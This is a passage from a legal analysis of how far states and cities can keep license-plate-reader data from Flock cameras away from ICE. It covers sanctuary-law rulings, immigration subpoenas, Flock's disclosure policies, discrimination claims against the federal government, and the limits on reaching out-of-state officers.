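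One part of Chicago's ordinance did restrict sharing immigration status itself. The judge upheld that part too, because she found that section 1373 could not override state or local law, according to the ILRC, an immigrant-rights group. If appeals courts accept her reasoning, Illinois would not need to show that plate data falls outside section 1373.

The Seventh Circuit heard the appeal on October 29, 2026, and did not rule that day. A Justice Department lawyer complained that federal agents had to wait outside jails and arrest people on the street because local officials would not share information. WTTW News' *Judges Weigh Trump Appeal After Lawsuit Seeking to Overturn, Illinois, Chicago Sanctuary* (2026) reports that Judge Rebecca Taibleson replied that Congress had "clearly stopped short of requiring" such help. Her comments suggest the state will win, although judges' questions don't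 always predict the ruling.

New York's Green Light Law is the closest parallel to a plate-reader law. It restricts the vehicle and address information that the motor vehicle department can share with immigration authorities, according to Reuters' *US judge tosses Trump challenge to New York immigration-related law* (2025). Others who receive the records must certify that they will not use them for civil immigration purposes or pass them to an agency that mainly enforces immigration law. This certification resembles the declaration Illinois requires before its police share plate data.

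Judge Anne Nardacci dismissed the federal challenge on December 23, 2025. Dawn (2025) reports that she found the administration could not identify a federal statute requiring New York to share the information for standard licenses. A state that may withhold the record connecting a car to its owner's address can probably also withhold records of where a camera photographed the car. The government appealed in February 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. State of New York*.

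Other judges have ruled similarly. One dismissed the Trump administration's suit over a Los Angeles ordinance that limits the sharing of data related to immigration status, according to Xinhua's *U.S. court dismisses Trump administration lawsuit over Los Angeles sanctuary city policy* (2026). The administration also lost in Minnesota (Law360's *Minn. Judge Tosses DOJ Sanctuary Policies Suit*) and over Boston's policy (Grawert (2026), in *Court Says Local Police Can't Be Forced to Spend Resources*). Somin (2026), in *Trump Loses Two More Sanctuary City Cases*, reports a rare federal win, but it depended on the Constitution's protection of contracts and so has little bearing on plate data. Most of these are trial-court decisions, which don't bind other judges, so the pending appeals will carry more weight.

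### Subpoenas and warrants

A state may refuse an informal request from ICE, but if a federal judge issues a warrant for plate records, its police must comply regardless of state law. The state laws largely avoid conflict with federal court orders. Washington allows disclosure that a judicial proceeding requires, Connecticut allows it under a judge's warrant, and the TRUST Act makes an exception for help that federal law requires.

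ICE can also issue its own subpoenas in immigration cases without a judge's approval. A recipient can refuse, and ICE must then ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena. The ACLU (2025) advises recipients that they need not obey a gag order in one of these subpoenas, so a city could tell the driver or the public about it.

The first Trump administration served immigration subpoenas on cities and states that would not cooperate. *The Immigration Subpoena Power* (Nash, 2025) describes this as retaliation and cites ICE leaders who said the agency had never before sent such subpoenas to law enforcement agencies. A city could argue that enforcing a subpoena for plate data would amount to commandeering. The federal government could answer that it wants existing records, which it could also demand from a private business. That answer is fairly strong for a sighting already in the database, but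 much weaker if ICE wants local police to watch for a car in the future.

Flock is less able than its customers to resist federal demands for data because the anti-commandeering doctrine protects governments, not companies. ICE could use a single subpoena to demand every sighting of a plate from Flock, regardless of which towns owned the cameras. If a federal court enforced the subpoena, Flock would probably have to comply despite a state's sharing limits or a city's settings.

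Flock Safety's *Does Flock Share Data With ICE?* (2026) says the company will not share customers' data without permission "unless required by law". Its *Flock Evidence Request Policy*, written when the default retention period was 30 days, says Flock tells customers about a demand unless the law forbids it or notice might endanger someone. The policy also requires a subpoena from a criminal investigation, which would exclude one for a purely civil deportation. Flock could refuse such a subpoena at first on that basis, but a company policy cannot override a court order.

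Flock's contracts matter more when the company can choose whether to hand over data. Frenkel and Isaac (2026) reported that technology companies can decide whether to comply with Homeland Security's administrative subpoenas. Some have given users time to challenge the subpoenas in court. The ACLU found that an earlier standard Flock agreement let the company disclose police data "for investigative purposes" even if the department had limited its own sharing. A city with that clause would have trouble objecting if Flock complied voluntarily. Flock's August 2026 terms give customers better grounds to object.

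Subpoenas are also slower than lookups. Under its policy, Flock usually takes ten business days to respond, but it now keeps data for only seven days by default. The records could be deleted before Flock replied unless it preserved them when the subpoena arrived. An officer who needed to find a car that night would still have good reason to ask a friend with Flock access to search for it.

### Would a ban on all outside agencies be safer?

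The doctrine of intergovernmental immunity bars a state from regulating the federal government directly or discriminating against it. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court struck down a workers' compensation law that applied only to federal contract workers at a nuclear site. The administration similarly argues that the non-cooperation laws single out immigration agents for worse treatment.

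Courts have mostly rejected the claim that a state discriminates against the federal government when it only withholds its own help. Judge Jenkins wrote that accepting this claim would provide "an end-run around the Tenth Amendment", according to Bloomberg Government's *Chicago Wins Dismissal of Trump Suit Over Sanctuary City Policy* (2025). In a case against Rochester, New York, the federal government could not identify anyone in a comparable position whom the city treated better, according to Bondurant, Krumins and colleagues (2025), in *United States v. The City of Rochester*. The Seventh Circuit held in 2022 that Illinois did not discriminate by forbidding its counties to hold immigration detainees for the federal government.

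States have a weaker legal case when they regulate federal agents themselves. Bilyk (2026), in *Judge*, reports that a federal challenge to Illinois laws on suing immigration agents survived the state's attempt to end it early. Connecticut put its plate-reader rules in a bill that also allowed such suits. A court could strike down the provision on suits and leave the plate-reader rules in force, because those rules govern what Connecticut's own agencies and their vendors may do.

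A ban on sharing data with all outside agencies is probably safer from legal challenge than one aimed at ICE and CBP. The California attorney general reads SB 34 as treating the Border Patrol the same as the police in Reno, which makes it hard to argue that the law discriminates against the federal government. The TRUST Act's database ban is more vulnerable to that argument because it names ICE and CBP. Illinois's plate-reader law also mentions immigration, but its ban covers requests from state and local jurisdictions, not federal ones.

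Connecticut's law is a less clear case. Police in Massachusetts can get plate data by signing a declaration, while a federal agency usually needs a warrant. The Justice Department could argue that the law treats those police better than federal agencies, whereas in Rochester it failed to find any group that was treated better. Connecticut would reply that police in Vermont and Texas also need a warrant, so the law does not single out the federal government. The state would probably win, but it could eliminate the Justice Department's argument by treating all outside agencies alike.

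Whether a ban is broad or narrow matters only for the discrimination claim. Under the anti-commandeering cases, a state may refuse to help with a single federal program, just as it may refuse to help with all of them.

### Officers in other states

None of these doctrines gives a state much control over an officer in another state who searches its cameras on ICE's behalf. A state's right to keep its own officers from helping ICE does not let it give orders to another state's officers. No court seems to have ruled on such a search, so any prediction of the outcome has to rest on general rules.

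If Virginia charged a Texas deputy with searching its plate data for an unlawful purpose, a Virginia court might agree to try him for a search made in Texas, but the state would still have to bring him to Virginia. The Constitution requires states to hand over fugitives, but a deputy who had never been to Virginia would not count as a fugitive from it. Texas's governor could refuse to send him, and probably would if the deputy had been helping ICE.

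A civil suit would face different obstacles. The Supreme Court held in 2019 that a state is immune from private suits in another state's courts unless it consents. An Illinois driver therefore could not sue Florida's wildlife commission in an Illinois court over its officers' searches. A county sheriff's office may not have that immunity, but it could argue that an Illinois court has no jurisdiction over it because a lookup across thousands of networks was not aimed at Illinois.

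Officers with delegated immigration powers have another defense. When they act under a 287(g) agreement, federal law treats them as federal officers for purposes of liability and immunity in civil suits. A driver who sued one of them could have to litigate the limits of federal immunity before the court reached the state's plate-reader law.

Cutting off access avoids these problems because the state acts only on its own police departments and the company that serves them. When Flock removed 47 outside agencies from Illinois's cameras, no court had to decide whether Illinois could punish those agencies' officers.
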